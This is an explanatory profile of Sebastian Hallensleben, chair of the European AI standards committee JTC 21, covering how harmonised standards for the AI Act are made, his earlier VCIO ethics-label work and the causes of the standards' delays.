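# Sebastian Hallensleben: chairing the European committee on AI standards, earlier work on AI ethics labels, and public statements

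## Who is Sebastian Hallensleben, and what does the chair of JTC 21 do?

Sebastian Hallensleben is a physicist by training who chairs JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's technical standards for artificial intelligence. JTC 21 belongs jointly to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Its main task at present is to write standards that support the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or that support the police, but the Act states these requirements in broad terms. The standards turn them into steps that engineers can carry out and auditors can check. If a company follows the standards, the authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the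 standards cover.

### Career

Hallensleben has a PhD in physics and began in IT development for the financial and telecoms sectors, according to *Sebastian Hallensleben*, a profile on the OECD's website. Early work also included international infrastructure projects for waste, energy and drinking water. Hallensleben later headed digitalisation and AI at VDE, the German Association for Electrical, Electronic and Information Technologies, and advised the German parliament, several federal ministries and the European Commission. While at VDE, Hallensleben also led the AI Ethics Impact Group, which in 2020 proposed a way to label the ethical qualities of AI systems.

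It is uncertain when Hallensleben left VDE. Hallensleben's *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025), a short paper submitted in October 2024, ends with a biography that lists the VDE job as a previous one and the current post as Chief Trust Officer at Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. The move therefore came before the paper appeared in 2025, and probably before the end of 2024. At Resaro, Hallensleben has been bringing companies together to develop quality measures for particular uses of AI, so that buyers can judge when a system is good enough to deploy.

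Hallensleben also co-chairs the work on AI risk and accountability at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The group set out to add requirements on AI governance to the OECD's existing guidance on responsible business conduct, and to point companies to standards they could use to meet them. Hallensleben has compared this to how the EU divides the work between law and standards.

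CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The exact date Hallensleben became chair is unclear, but CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024), a slide deck dated 5 February 2024, names Hallensleben in that role. CEN-CENELEC (2026) still named Hallensleben as chair in a news item about a conference held in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July 2026. Under the organisations' general rules, a first term lasts at most six years, so a chair who took office at the founding would need an extension by June 2027.

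### How a requirement becomes a harmonised standard

The EU has regulated many products in this way since 1985. Legislators set the "essential requirements", and standards bodies supply the technical detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Quality management is a good example because it was the first part of the AI Act for which a standard completed the whole process. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, which is roughly a set of documented procedures for developing, checking and maintaining what they sell.

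The path starts with a standardisation request, the Commission's formal order for standards. Without one, no standard can later gain legal effect. The Commission issued its first AI request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The order has ten items:

1. risk management
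2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record keeping through logs
4. transparency towards users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management
10. conformity assessment, meaning the procedures for checking that a system complies

The Commission wants the standard for item nine to cover every element of Article 17. The same standard should help with Article 11, on technical documentation, which has no item of its own.

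The order lists Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, but other accounts differ. The European Commission listed Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Article 9, on risk management, is the first item in the order, so its absence from the Commission's reply looks like a slip. Hallensleben's slides for a May 2025 workshop, *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*, give Articles 8 to 15.

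CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, but they cannot accept one conditionally. According to CEN-CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a training course for committee officers, acceptance is therefore a commitment to deliver on time, and only a new request can change the terms. The order of June 2025 set a deadline of 31 August 2025, which the committee missed.

Working groups of experts draft the standards. National standards bodies appoint most of these experts, but they serve in a personal capacity. JTC 21's Working Group 2 was assigned the standard on quality management (DIN, 2026). Europe needed its own standard because the Commission had examined ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and rejected it for this purpose. The Commission found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk, which the AI Act defines as the probability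 of harm combined with its severity, and in what the management system is meant to achieve.

Commission officials follow the drafting closely but do none of it themselves. Seven had registered as observers in JTC 21 when the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in progress and found problems with their level of technical detail and how they fitted together. Each harmonised standard also needs an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. A standard need not cover a whole article, but the annex must accurately show how much the standard covers.

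When a draft is ready, it goes to Enquiry, where national bodies vote on it and anyone may comment. The quality management draft was the first of the AI Act standards to enter Enquiry, on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. After Enquiry, the working group helps to assess the comments and revises the text where necessary. National bodies then hold a Formal Vote on the result. They can skip this second vote if the Enquiry vote was positive, an option the Longterm Wiki mentions among the October 2025 measures to speed up the AI standards.

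CEN and CENELEC adopted the finished standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Adoption obliges the national bodies to publish the text as an identical national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. The standard will not help companies under the AI Act until the Commission assesses it and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

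The Commission decided to assess the AI standards with its own staff, using a checklist it had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether other people could reproduce the tests, and whether the standard avoids interpreting the law. EN 18286 passed, and its citation took effect on 14 October 2026, almost three and a half years after the first request. The European Parliament and the member states can still object to a standard after citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

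Once a harmonised standard is cited, following it gives a company a presumption of conformity. Public authorities then have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies can still ignore the standard and show compliance by other means. The documents differ on whether the presumption extends to quality management, which Article 17 of the Act covers. In its summary of Article 40 as it then stood, the order of June 2025 applies the presumption only to Articles 9 to 15. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman treats Article 17 as a requirement for which a standard can also provide the presumption.

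### The committee

JTC 21 has five working groups:

- WG 1, the Strategic Advisory Group
- WG 2, on operational aspects
- WG 3, on engineering aspects
- WG 4, on foundational and societal aspects
- WG 5, on cybersecurity, which works with the telecoms standards body ETSI, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and another CEN-CENELEC committee

WG 2 does a large share of the AI Act work, since it handles risk management, conformity assessment and quality management. Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms in standard-setting, runs the group as its convenor. WG 1 hosts a forum on technical coherence between the standards and a task group on inclusiveness.

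The Danish standards body provides the secretariat. In early 2024 the secretary was Kim Skov Hilding, and the vice-chair, Patrick Bezombes, also ran WG 1.

In May 2025 Hallensleben said that about 200 experts from some 25 countries worked directly in JTC 21, with more than 1,000 others in national committees. Hallensleben's paper, finished about half a year earlier, gave "more than 140" direct experts and an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 at national level, spread over more than 40 work items, and called this the biggest standardisation effort in Europe to date. The national committees matter because the formal members of JTC 21 are the national bodies, which hold the votes. Each national body should send no more than three delegates to a committee meeting.

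### What the chair can and cannot do

CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) give the chair two duties: conducting the committee's meetings and guiding the secretariat. The chair must be strictly impartial, must set aside any national point of view, and has no vote.

The chair's remaining work is largely getting people to agree. They must do everything possible to reach a unanimous decision and, failing that, to seek consensus. If consensus is impossible, the national members can decide by majority, with any sustained opposition recorded. Hallensleben's account of consensus in the 2025 paper is more demanding than a majority vote, since work on a draft continues until most stakeholders can agree, and "most" generally means close to unanimity. A chair who holds to that reading will tend to allow more discussion before a vote, which can make agreements more durable but also slower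 to reach.

The chair and the secretary must also find groups that a standard will affect but that have no seat on the committee, and "try to pull them into the work", as Hallensleben writes. The chair can invite a trade union or a patients' association but cannot pay or appoint its experts. How far JTC 21 has succeeded in including such groups is in dispute. In meetings, the chair is supposed to step in when participants behave improperly. CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026) adds that repeated trouble should go to the national member concerned, which then has to act.

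A chair may speak for CEN and CENELEC at other organisations' meetings with permission from the head of the Technical Board, which supervises all the committees. As chair, Hallensleben gave a keynote on the AI Act standards at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) and another keynote there a year later.

Others make the larger decisions. The Commission chooses the subjects and sets the deadline, although representatives of the committees concerned can warn that a date is unrealistic while a request is still a draft. The working groups write the text, the national bodies vote on it, and the Commission decides whether to cite it. The Technical Board approves each committee's work programme, rules on appeals and appoints the chair, whom the committee's secretariat nominates. It can also intervene in how a committee works. In October 2025 the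 boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

The chair influences the standards indirectly, by handling disagreements, trying to bring in missing groups, and explaining the work to the public. Hallensleben is not their author, and he could not have delivered them on time simply by ordering it.

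### Standards and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has a second set of practical instructions that readers often confuse with the JTC 21 standards: the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. These are models, such as large language models, that can serve many different purposes. Hallensleben's slides of May 2025 compare the two:

| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
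| Subject | AI systems in high-risk uses, Articles 8 to 15 | General-purpose models, Articles 53 and 55 |
| Kind of AI | All types | Generative AI only |
| Place in the value chain | Late | Early |
| Procedure | Existing CEN-CENELEC rules | A process created for the purpose, under the AI Office |
| Who decides | National standards bodies | The AI Office |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises the Act. For example, a company that trains a large language model is "early" and would turn to the Code, while a company that builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of that model is "late" and would turn to the standards.

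Hallensleben's paper describes the making of the Code as somewhat similar to standardisation, since many stakeholders took part, but as top-down and on a much shorter schedule. The process also left the committee's role unclear. At the time of writing, JTC 21 had no work item on the specifics of generative AI, partly because the first draft of the Commission's request dated from May 2022, before generative AI was added to the draft Act. In May 2025, Hallensleben expected the Commission to start a new standardisation request, based on the Code, in the second half of that year.

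The Code and harmonised standards are both voluntary, but only a harmonised standard can give the presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof. A developer that signs the Code gets a recognised way to show that it is meeting its obligations, but not that shift. The slides omit this difference, although it is the one that matters most to a company's lawyers.

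## How did the AI Ethics Impact Group propose to rate AI systems?

A year before JTC 21 existed, Hallensleben led an attempt to grade the ethical qualities of AI systems with letters, much as the EU's energy label grades household appliances. VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation and think tank, formed the AI Ethics Impact Group for this purpose. Its 17 members included computer scientists, philosophers, physicists, engineers and social scientists, most of them from German universities and research institutes. The group published its method in *From Principles to Practice* in April 2020.

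Hallensleben ran the project, but its two central ideas came from others. The four-level method was based on work by the philosopher Christoph Hubig, and the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig had developed the risk classification for a federation of German consumer organisations. Hallensleben linked the project to standardisation as convenor of the CEN-CENELEC focus group on AI, which preceded JTC 21. The AI Ethics Impact Group ended its paper by asking European standards committees to complete the work.

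### Principles that nobody could check

By 2020 there were well over a hundred sets of ethical guidelines for AI, and they largely agreed with each other. In *Operationalising Trust*, a summer school lecture, Hallensleben (2023) showed a comparison of 21 such documents, in which privacy, accountability and fairness each appear 17 times. This agreement had little practical use because customers and regulators had no agreed way to tell whether a company that promised a fair and transparent system had kept its promise.

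The group proposed a standard description of each system, such as "privacy A, transparency D, fairness B", which would draw on both the system's own properties and how people built and used it. The lecture slides show two other ways to deal with ethics through standards. One is to write down explicit moral rules, for example that a child's life counts for more than an old person's. The other is to standardise only how companies make ethical decisions, for instance through ethics boards. The group feared that a focus on procedures alone would invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments.

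### From a value to an observable, and back to a grade

The method's name, VCIO, stands for its four levels:

- values, which express a general ethical concern
- criteria, which define when a system fulfils or violates a value
- indicators, which are questions that help to tell whether the system meets a criterion
- observables, which are the possible answers to each question, ranked from best to worst

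For example, the group defined the value "transparency" as the ability to explain and interpret a system, including its model and data. It placed 12 indicators under three criteria: disclosure of the data's origin, disclosure of the model's properties, and accessibility, which covers who can obtain and understand the information. The first indicator is whether the origin of the data is documented. It has three observables, ranked from best to worst: the developer logs all training and operating data and tracks versions; an intermediary, such as the data supplier, does so; or nobody logs or controls the data.

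An assessor then has to turn 12 answers into one letter. The group suggested five to seven grades, with A for complete or nearly complete fulfilment. It considered taking an average, as schools do with maths tests, where a good mark can make up for a bad one. It preferred minimum requirements, as in water quality ratings, where too much phosphate lowers the rating whatever the salt level, because it saw every indicator as a necessary condition. If a company checks its system for bias but does nothing about the bias it finds, the effect is the same as if it had never checked.

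Suppose logging by the supplier were enough for a C in transparency but not for a B. The system could then get no better than a C, even with the best possible answers to the other 11 questions. A company therefore gains nothing by improving a single indicator beyond the minimum for its grade, so the group suggested adding a plus sign to the letter to reward such improvements.

These thresholds remained hypothetical. The group wrote tables for only three values (transparency, justice and accountability), did not attach letters to the answers, and warned that the tables were not detailed enough for direct use.

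### Why the label is not a certificate

The proposed label has one letter for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. It has no overall grade.

The letter grades describe a system regardless of how it is used. The group's example is software that estimates whether a convicted criminal will reoffend. It would get the same grades whether a court used it to decide on parole or a social service used it to plan support after release. A level of transparency that is acceptable for planning support may be far too low for a parole decision, so the label alone cannot show that a system is ethical. In his 2023 slides, Hallensleben calls the choice of acceptable levels "a political decision, taken differently in every jurisdiction".

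To help regulators make that choice, the group added a separate classification of uses with two dimensions. The first is the intensity of the potential harm, which depends on the effects on fundamental rights, the number of people affected and the consequences for society as a whole. The second is how far people depend on the decision. They depend on it less if a human reviews the output, or if they can switch to another system or challenge the result. The group rejected simply multiplying damage by probability, since this would equate the risk of leaving home without an umbrella before a storm with that of a nuclear accident.

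The same recommendation algorithm can therefore fall into different classes. It poses little risk when it selects clothing advertisements, more when it selects job advertisements, and much more when it controls access to medicines. The group described five classes:

| Class | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 0 | No rating needed; the group expected most AI systems to be here |
| 1 | A way to test the system from outside, and an explanation of its role in the decision |
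| 2 | Disclosure of the input data to an audience that the regulator chooses, and quality claims that outsiders can verify |
| 3 | Only decisions that humans can understand, with information that experts can check in a reasonable time |
| 4 | No AI at all, as with autonomous weapons |

A regulator could then connect the classes to the label, for example by requiring at least a B for every value in class 2.

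### The 2022 specification

VDE published a much more detailed version in April 2022 as VDE SPEC 90012, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022). Hallensleben again led the project. Nine of the 17 experts in the project group worked for BASF, Siemens or SAP, and none came from a consumer organisation or a trade union. VDE's rules for such documents do not require all affected groups to take part, and VDE published no draft for comment. The specification therefore has much less standing than a European standard.

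It covers five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. These are broken down into 15 criteria and 53 indicators, with answers graded from A to G. For example, an A for the origin of data now requires structured datasheets that record who collected the data, how they collected it and how they handled it.

Indicators affect the result in different ways:

- Score indicators simply count towards an average.
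- Negative anchor indicators are necessary conditions. A G on one of them gives the whole criterion a G.
- Positive anchor indicators are sufficient conditions. An A on one of them gives the whole criterion an A.

Assessors can also skip some indicators that do not apply, such as certain privacy questions when a system collects no personal data.

The assessor looks at the anchors first. If they do not settle the matter, the assessor converts the letters into scores, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G, and takes the rounded average. In the specification's own example, a criterion has one indicator with an A and one with a B:

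(0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, which rounds to 1, so the criterion gets a B.

The assessor then averages the grades for the criteria in the same way to grade the value. Transparency has four criteria. If one got the B above and the others got C, D and C, the average would be (1 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 4 = 2, so transparency would get a C.

The instruction to round the average "to the next integer" could mean rounding to the nearest whole number or always rounding up. The example does not settle this, because 0.5 becomes 1 either way. An average of 0.25 would give an A under the first reading and a B under the second.

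### What changed between 2020 and 2022

The most important change was from minimum requirements to averages. The 2020 group had insisted that a good result on one indicator must not make up for a bad result on another, but averaging allows this. Negative anchors could have kept some of the earlier strictness, and Hallensleben's 2023 slides use documentation of the data's origin as an example of one. But the published tables mark no indicator as a negative anchor and only one, on the anonymity of data, as a positive anchor. No anchors are used when the assessor combines criteria into a value.

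In 2020 environmental sustainability was a separate value, but the specification makes it one of three criteria for fairness, alongside fairness during development and working conditions in the supply chain. A system with a G for fairness during development and an A for each of the others would score (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, which is a C. A company that had done nothing about bias could therefore get a C for fairness by using renewable energy, recycling its hardware and monitoring its suppliers.

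The specification quotes the 2020 paper at length but replaces "AI ethics" with "AI trustworthiness". The consortium tried to make the specification compatible with the AI Act, which was then still a proposal.

### How well does the method hold up?

A single letter can hide many value judgements, because someone has to choose the indicators, decide which answer deserves a B, and set the weight of each criterion. The AI Ethics Impact Group acknowledged this, saying that nobody can logically deduce criteria or indicators from a value. It gave the example of a lake. People who drink the water want little phosphate in it, while people who fish there may want more, so the meaning of "water quality" depends on whose interests count. The group proposed that the people concerned should negotiate the choices at every level. This is reasonable, but the small consortium behind the 2022 specification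 fell well short of that standard.

Some of the resulting choices are generous to companies. The only question under one of the three privacy criteria is whether the organisation complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A company that complies gets an A, the top grade, for obeying a law that already binds it.

Self-assessment is a further weakness. The 2020 group left largely open who would assess systems, but it first suggested that grades A to D would need an independent assessment, while manufacturers could declare E to G themselves. This would have required checks for the higher grades, where companies have most reason to exaggerate. Hallensleben's 2023 slides show both self-declaration and external audit as ways to get the label, without tying either to particular grades. Self-declaration is especially risky because many indicators cover documents and procedures rather than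 results. For example, an A for fairness metrics requires several metrics, developed with affected groups and open to the public, but the system does not have to score well on any of them.

Grades are also hard to compare across uses. The group tried to solve this by keeping the rating separate from the risk class, but the importance of a particular failure can depend on the use. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand examined this problem at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025). Rafaela Hillerbrand had been a member of the 2020 group, so their work extends the group's own and is not an independent test of it.

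The KIT version, VPCIO, adds a level of principles between values and criteria. Values describe what is good, such as well-being, while principles guide action, such as respect for autonomy. The researchers applied it to a robot that searches for radiological hazards and to an app that swaps faces in pictures. In an invented scenario, the robot detects people of colour 50% of the time and other people 95% of the time. They argued that this failure should lower the whole rating for justice, because people's lives may depend on being detected. If the app worked less well on some skin tones, they thought averaging the ratings might be acceptable, provided that users can see the low rating for non-discrimination.

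The choice can change a grade. In another of their examples, a necessary security indicator gets a D, which counts as a failure for the robot. The value of well-being then gets a B if the failure affects only its own criterion, and a D if it carries up to the value itself. Martin and colleagues concluded that people must adapt the model to each use. This makes the grades more meaningful for a particular system, but a B for a robot and a B for an app may then rest on different rules. If buyers cannot compare grades across products, a label meant to work like the energy label is much less appealing.

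### Did any product carry the label?

No evidence has emerged that any product carried the label. In October 2022, VDE and the French consortium Confiance.ai agreed to create a joint label by 2023. Hallensleben said in VDE's announcement that he was confident only products with the joint label would ultimately succeed, in Europe and elsewhere, but so far this prediction has been wrong.

The label also needed an organisation to run it. In slides from July 2023, Hallensleben described an AI Trust Alliance, then "under construction", which companies would join to license the label and register their products. Two and a half years later, in the Nicosia talk *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*, Hallensleben (2026) still described the alliance's stakeholders as "in the discussions". VDE continues to present the specification on its website as a way to evaluate trust in AI.

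### From ethics grades to quality indicators

Hallensleben has since proposed a different form of rating. *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)* (Hallensleben, 2025) compares buying AI to visiting a car dealer who insists that a car is fast, safe and cheap to run but cannot give any figures. It proposes a separate set of quality indicators for each type of use, such as customer service chatbots, drone landing systems or deepfake detectors. Each set would have about two dozen indicators with a handful of levels (Resaro, Hallensleben's employer, uses five).

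Automated tests would provide much of the evidence. In the Nicosia talk, Hallensleben contrasted them with "reams of documentation", which many indicators in the VDE specification require. He also treated compliance with the law as the expected baseline and not as a sign of quality. By that standard, obeying the GDPR would no longer earn an A.

The new approach also no longer applies one description to all uses. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* (2026) explains why, using fairness as an example. For a chatbot, fairness may be about biased language. For an image recognition system, it is often about differences in error rates between groups, and for a hiring tool it may mean equal opportunity. A buyer could compare two chatbots on such an index, but not a chatbot with a hiring tool.

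Even with tests, someone has to use judgement to choose the indicators and decide what is good enough. Partnership on AI and Resaro accept that no single threshold fits every use. They also warn that vendors optimise their products for public benchmarks, so the scores stop reflecting real performance. The same could happen to a quality index once buyers rely on it, particularly if vendors can run the tests in advance.

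Hallensleben has a commercial interest in this idea, since Resaro sells AI testing and started the ASQI project. The company's testing platform for defence, public safety and critical civil uses relies on ASQI indicators, according to the OECD's *Resaro's Approved Intelligence Platform (AIP)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools. Resaro has also released open-source software that lets organisations run their own indices without hiring the company. But it still stands to gain if more buyers demand measurable quality, as Hallensleben urged them to do in Nicosia. His title slide there listed both his Resaro post and his role as JTC 21 chair, and several of the slides on quality came from a Resaro company presentation. The audience could therefore see his commercial interest, but he was presenting the case for Resaro's approach while chairing JTC 21.

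## Why are the AI Act standards late?

The standards are late mainly because the Commission ordered something new and contested on a schedule that was too short. It gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months, about a third of the time a European standard takes on average. Hallensleben blames the difficulty of the subject and the range of interests involved, and other accounts largely agree. His list of causes leaves out two others: the EU finished the law more than a year after ordering the standards, and the committee's experts quarrelled over how to run the work.

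### Two missed deadlines

The Commission's first order, in May 2023, set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In January 2025 it circulated its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), which proposed moving the deadline to 31 August 2025. Journalists were already reporting the August deadline in April, although the Commission did not adopt the change until 23 June. Neither order set the autumn 2025 deadline that some accounts give.

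In September 2025, the JTC 21 secretariat told EU governments that the new deadline was August 2026. Its slides, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), contradict the order on this deadline. The secretariat may have confused the deadline with the date when the high-risk rules were then due to apply.

The second deadline could not realistically be met even when the Commission adopted it. It left ten weeks to finish the work, which CEN-CENELEC had said in April would run into 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. CEN and CENELEC could have refused the new order, but the old one would then have stayed in force, with a deadline that had already passed.

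### Hallensleben's forecasts

Hallensleben's forecasts were also too optimistic. On 1 August 2024, the day the AI Act entered into force, he told the news service MLex that the Commission would probably push back the April deadline. Brandstätter (2024) reported in *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says* that the standards should be complete by the end of 2025.

Three later forecasts come from slides. One deck, Hallensleben's *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* (2025), has 15 September on its title slide but a November date in its file name. The November date is more likely to be right, because the deck describes the Enquiry on quality management, which began on 30 October, as already under way.

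| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Standards complete by the end of 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopted the first one in July 2026 |
| May 2025 | Enquiry mostly from the third quarter of 2025 | The first draft entered Enquiry on 30 October, in the fourth quarter |
| November 2025 | Enquiry mostly starting between November 2025 and February 2026 | The draft on logging entered Enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
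| January 2026 | Enquiry mostly between November 2025 and May 2026 | The draft on logging met this forecast by three days |

The word "mostly" allows for some exceptions, but the end of the forecast period moved by three months between November and January, in only about ten weeks. The committee's next step is to work through the comments. In May 2025 Hallensleben expected most of this work in late 2025 and early 2026, and in November he expected it in the second quarter of 2026. His January 2026 slides give no date for it.

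The secretariat's forecasts were more cautious, and both were right. In September 2025 it expected the first mature drafts to be ready for public comment in the fourth quarter and the first standards in the second half of 2026.

### Do the explanations hold up?

Hallensleben names "standardising at the frontier of research" as one of the main difficulties. The Commission's draft of January 2025 supports this, describing the work as the first attempt to write detailed specifications, such as test methods, for high-risk AI under product safety law, especially for risks to fundamental rights. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and tracks the standards on a public website, also wrote that regulators wanted standards in areas with "no existing state of the art".

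The order made this harder because it requires the standards to reflect the state of the art, which the European Commission defines partly as what is "accepted as good practice in technology". A committee on lifts can write down what good lift engineers already do, but for many questions about AI, JTC 21 had to work out good practice and get it accepted at the same time.

Hallensleben's second explanation for the delay is that participants have different interests. He lists divisions between large and small companies, EU and non-EU companies, AI providers and the organisations that use their systems, and industry and civil society. Some participants want a standard to be perfect or detailed, while others want it to be lightweight or on time. In his view, the committee has to produce both a set of documents and a consensus behind them, and the documents get their legitimacy from that consensus.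 He also complains about attempts to renegotiate the Act and about stakeholders who will not compromise.

The secretariat also says that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The committee's size and its members' inexperience probably slowed everything down, but they cannot explain why some drafts took so much longer than others. The same committee finished the quality management standard under the same rules. Companies have decades of experience with quality management but not with measuring bias or human oversight, so the subject matter probably explains much of the difference.

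The standards also have to fit together. Hallensleben mentions the "worlds" of safety and security, whose specialists must write compatible requirements for the same system. His remedy was JTC 21's group on technical coherence. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, reports that the committee's overview of how the standards fit together was still unfinished in July 2026.

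He also attributes the delay to disagreement about what the Act means and what a standard needs before the Commission will cite it. The Commission followed the drafting, assessed the results itself and supplied papers from its Joint Research Centre on controversial topics. But for the first 14 months the experts had no final law to interpret. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, less than ten months before the original deadline, and the Commission did not update the technical requirements in its order until June 2025.

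The late law is a good explanation for missing the first deadline. It explains less of the later delay, because Hallensleben kept forecasting later dates after the text was final. The updated order may explain some of that delay, although the Commission had shown its planned changes in January 2025.

The last cause Hallensleben lists is the relationship with international standards, which differ from the European ones in content and timing. JTC 21 tries to adopt international standards, with changes if necessary, or to develop them in parallel. The Commission allows this only if the international standards are compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of the timing problem. The European draft on quality management overtook an international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, whose drafters had reached consensus but whose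 ballot had not begun. ISO/IEC 24970 was still in development in July 2026.

Writing a purely European standard was not necessarily quicker, however. JTC 21 also has its own draft on logging, prEN 18229-1. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for submitting the draft to Enquiry, and it was more than 15 months late.

Poor management of the committee's work may also have contributed to the delay. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated debates over "working methods, participation rules, and governance". He does not blame Hallensleben, and he sees the disputes as a real conflict between speed and consensus. He was writing after the first draft had gone out for comment, when the committee was already late, so some of these disputes may have resulted from the delay rather than caused it. But in September 2025 the secretariat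 promised to shorten administrative processing times, which suggests there was some time to save.

The strongest evidence that the schedule was too short comes from the Commission, which puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The quality management standard missed its original deadline by more than 14 months, but it took a little over three years from the first order to adoption, well below that average.

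Smith also points to similar delays in other fields. Manufacturers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity obligations until 2025, so nearly all had to plan for expensive outside assessments. Revising a cement standard has taken more than a decade, and Smith says AI is probably harder to standardise than cement.

### The October 2025 shortcut

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called exceptional measures to get the standards out by the fourth quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six delayed drafts and send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The drafts would then go to Enquiry as usual.

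The boards also decided that a draft with a positive Enquiry result would skip the Formal Vote. According to CEN-CENELEC, the committee would address the Enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start immediately after publishing the first. A company could therefore base its compliance work on a first edition with known problems that the committee had left for the second.

Several members of JTC 21 objected. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS, reports their warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. They feared that a smaller group and fewer steps would weaken this principle, on which European standards rest. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement was especially difficult.

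CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that it had consulted the groups that represent small firms, consumers and workers, and that anyone could still comment during the Enquiry. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge about consensus, because people outside the drafting group had less power to change the text. The working groups would see it near the end, and public comments might have no effect until the second edition.

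Hallensleben does not seem to have commented publicly on the decision itself. His closest comment was in the slides of November 2025, where he listed "procedural exceptions" among the remedies for time pressure, along with more staff time from CEN-CENELEC and the national bodies. The slide said these remedies would leave "more time for consensus building", the opposite of what the critics predicted. He has a point about administrative steps, since time saved on paperwork can go into negotiation. But the use of a drafting group also meant that fewer people took part in some of the negotiation.

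His slides from November and January still show a stage between the Enquiry and the final text for integrating feedback. It is unclear how this fits with the boards' plan to defer comments to the next version.

So far the shortcut has not produced the promised standards. The quality management draft went to Enquiry two weeks after the boards met, too soon for the new group to have made much difference. None of the drafts on trustworthiness, datasets or bias had become a published standard by late October 2026.

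### "A few more months"

While the committee was falling behind, reports emerged that the Commission might pause the Act. Hallensleben argued against a long pause in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He wrote it with Kai Zenner, who runs the office of Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament.

In *Don't abandon our values*, Zenner and Hallensleben accepted that the Act needed simplification and "even some recalibration", and thought that a few more months to prepare for the high-risk rules "might even be imperative". But they called long-term suspension a major strategic error. They argued that it would prolong legal uncertainty for European AI companies and confirm the criticism that the EU is good at writing laws and bad at enforcing them. They also objected to giving way to the United States, which had reportedly asked the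 EU to stop enforcing the Act.

They wanted a compliance package for small firms, possibly a single EU agency to enforce digital laws, and an industrial strategy, rather than a retreat. The strategy would cover computing power, cloud services and "AI quality with measurable indicators", the last of which is Resaro's line of business. The byline lists Hallensleben's posts at Resaro and JTC 21.

The piece's only comment on the standards is that they "still need a lot of work", although their absence was one of the main arguments for a pause. It also does not explain how many months would be too many.

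In late 2025 the Commission proposed to apply the high-risk rules only once standards and other support tools were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. This would have protected companies from having to comply without standards, but it would also have given anyone who wanted to delay the law a reason to delay the standards.

The EU ended up with fixed dates. The postponement is part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The new dates appear in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that the Parliament updated in October 2026:

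| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Parliament's note names the missing standards as one reason for the change. Another was that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act.

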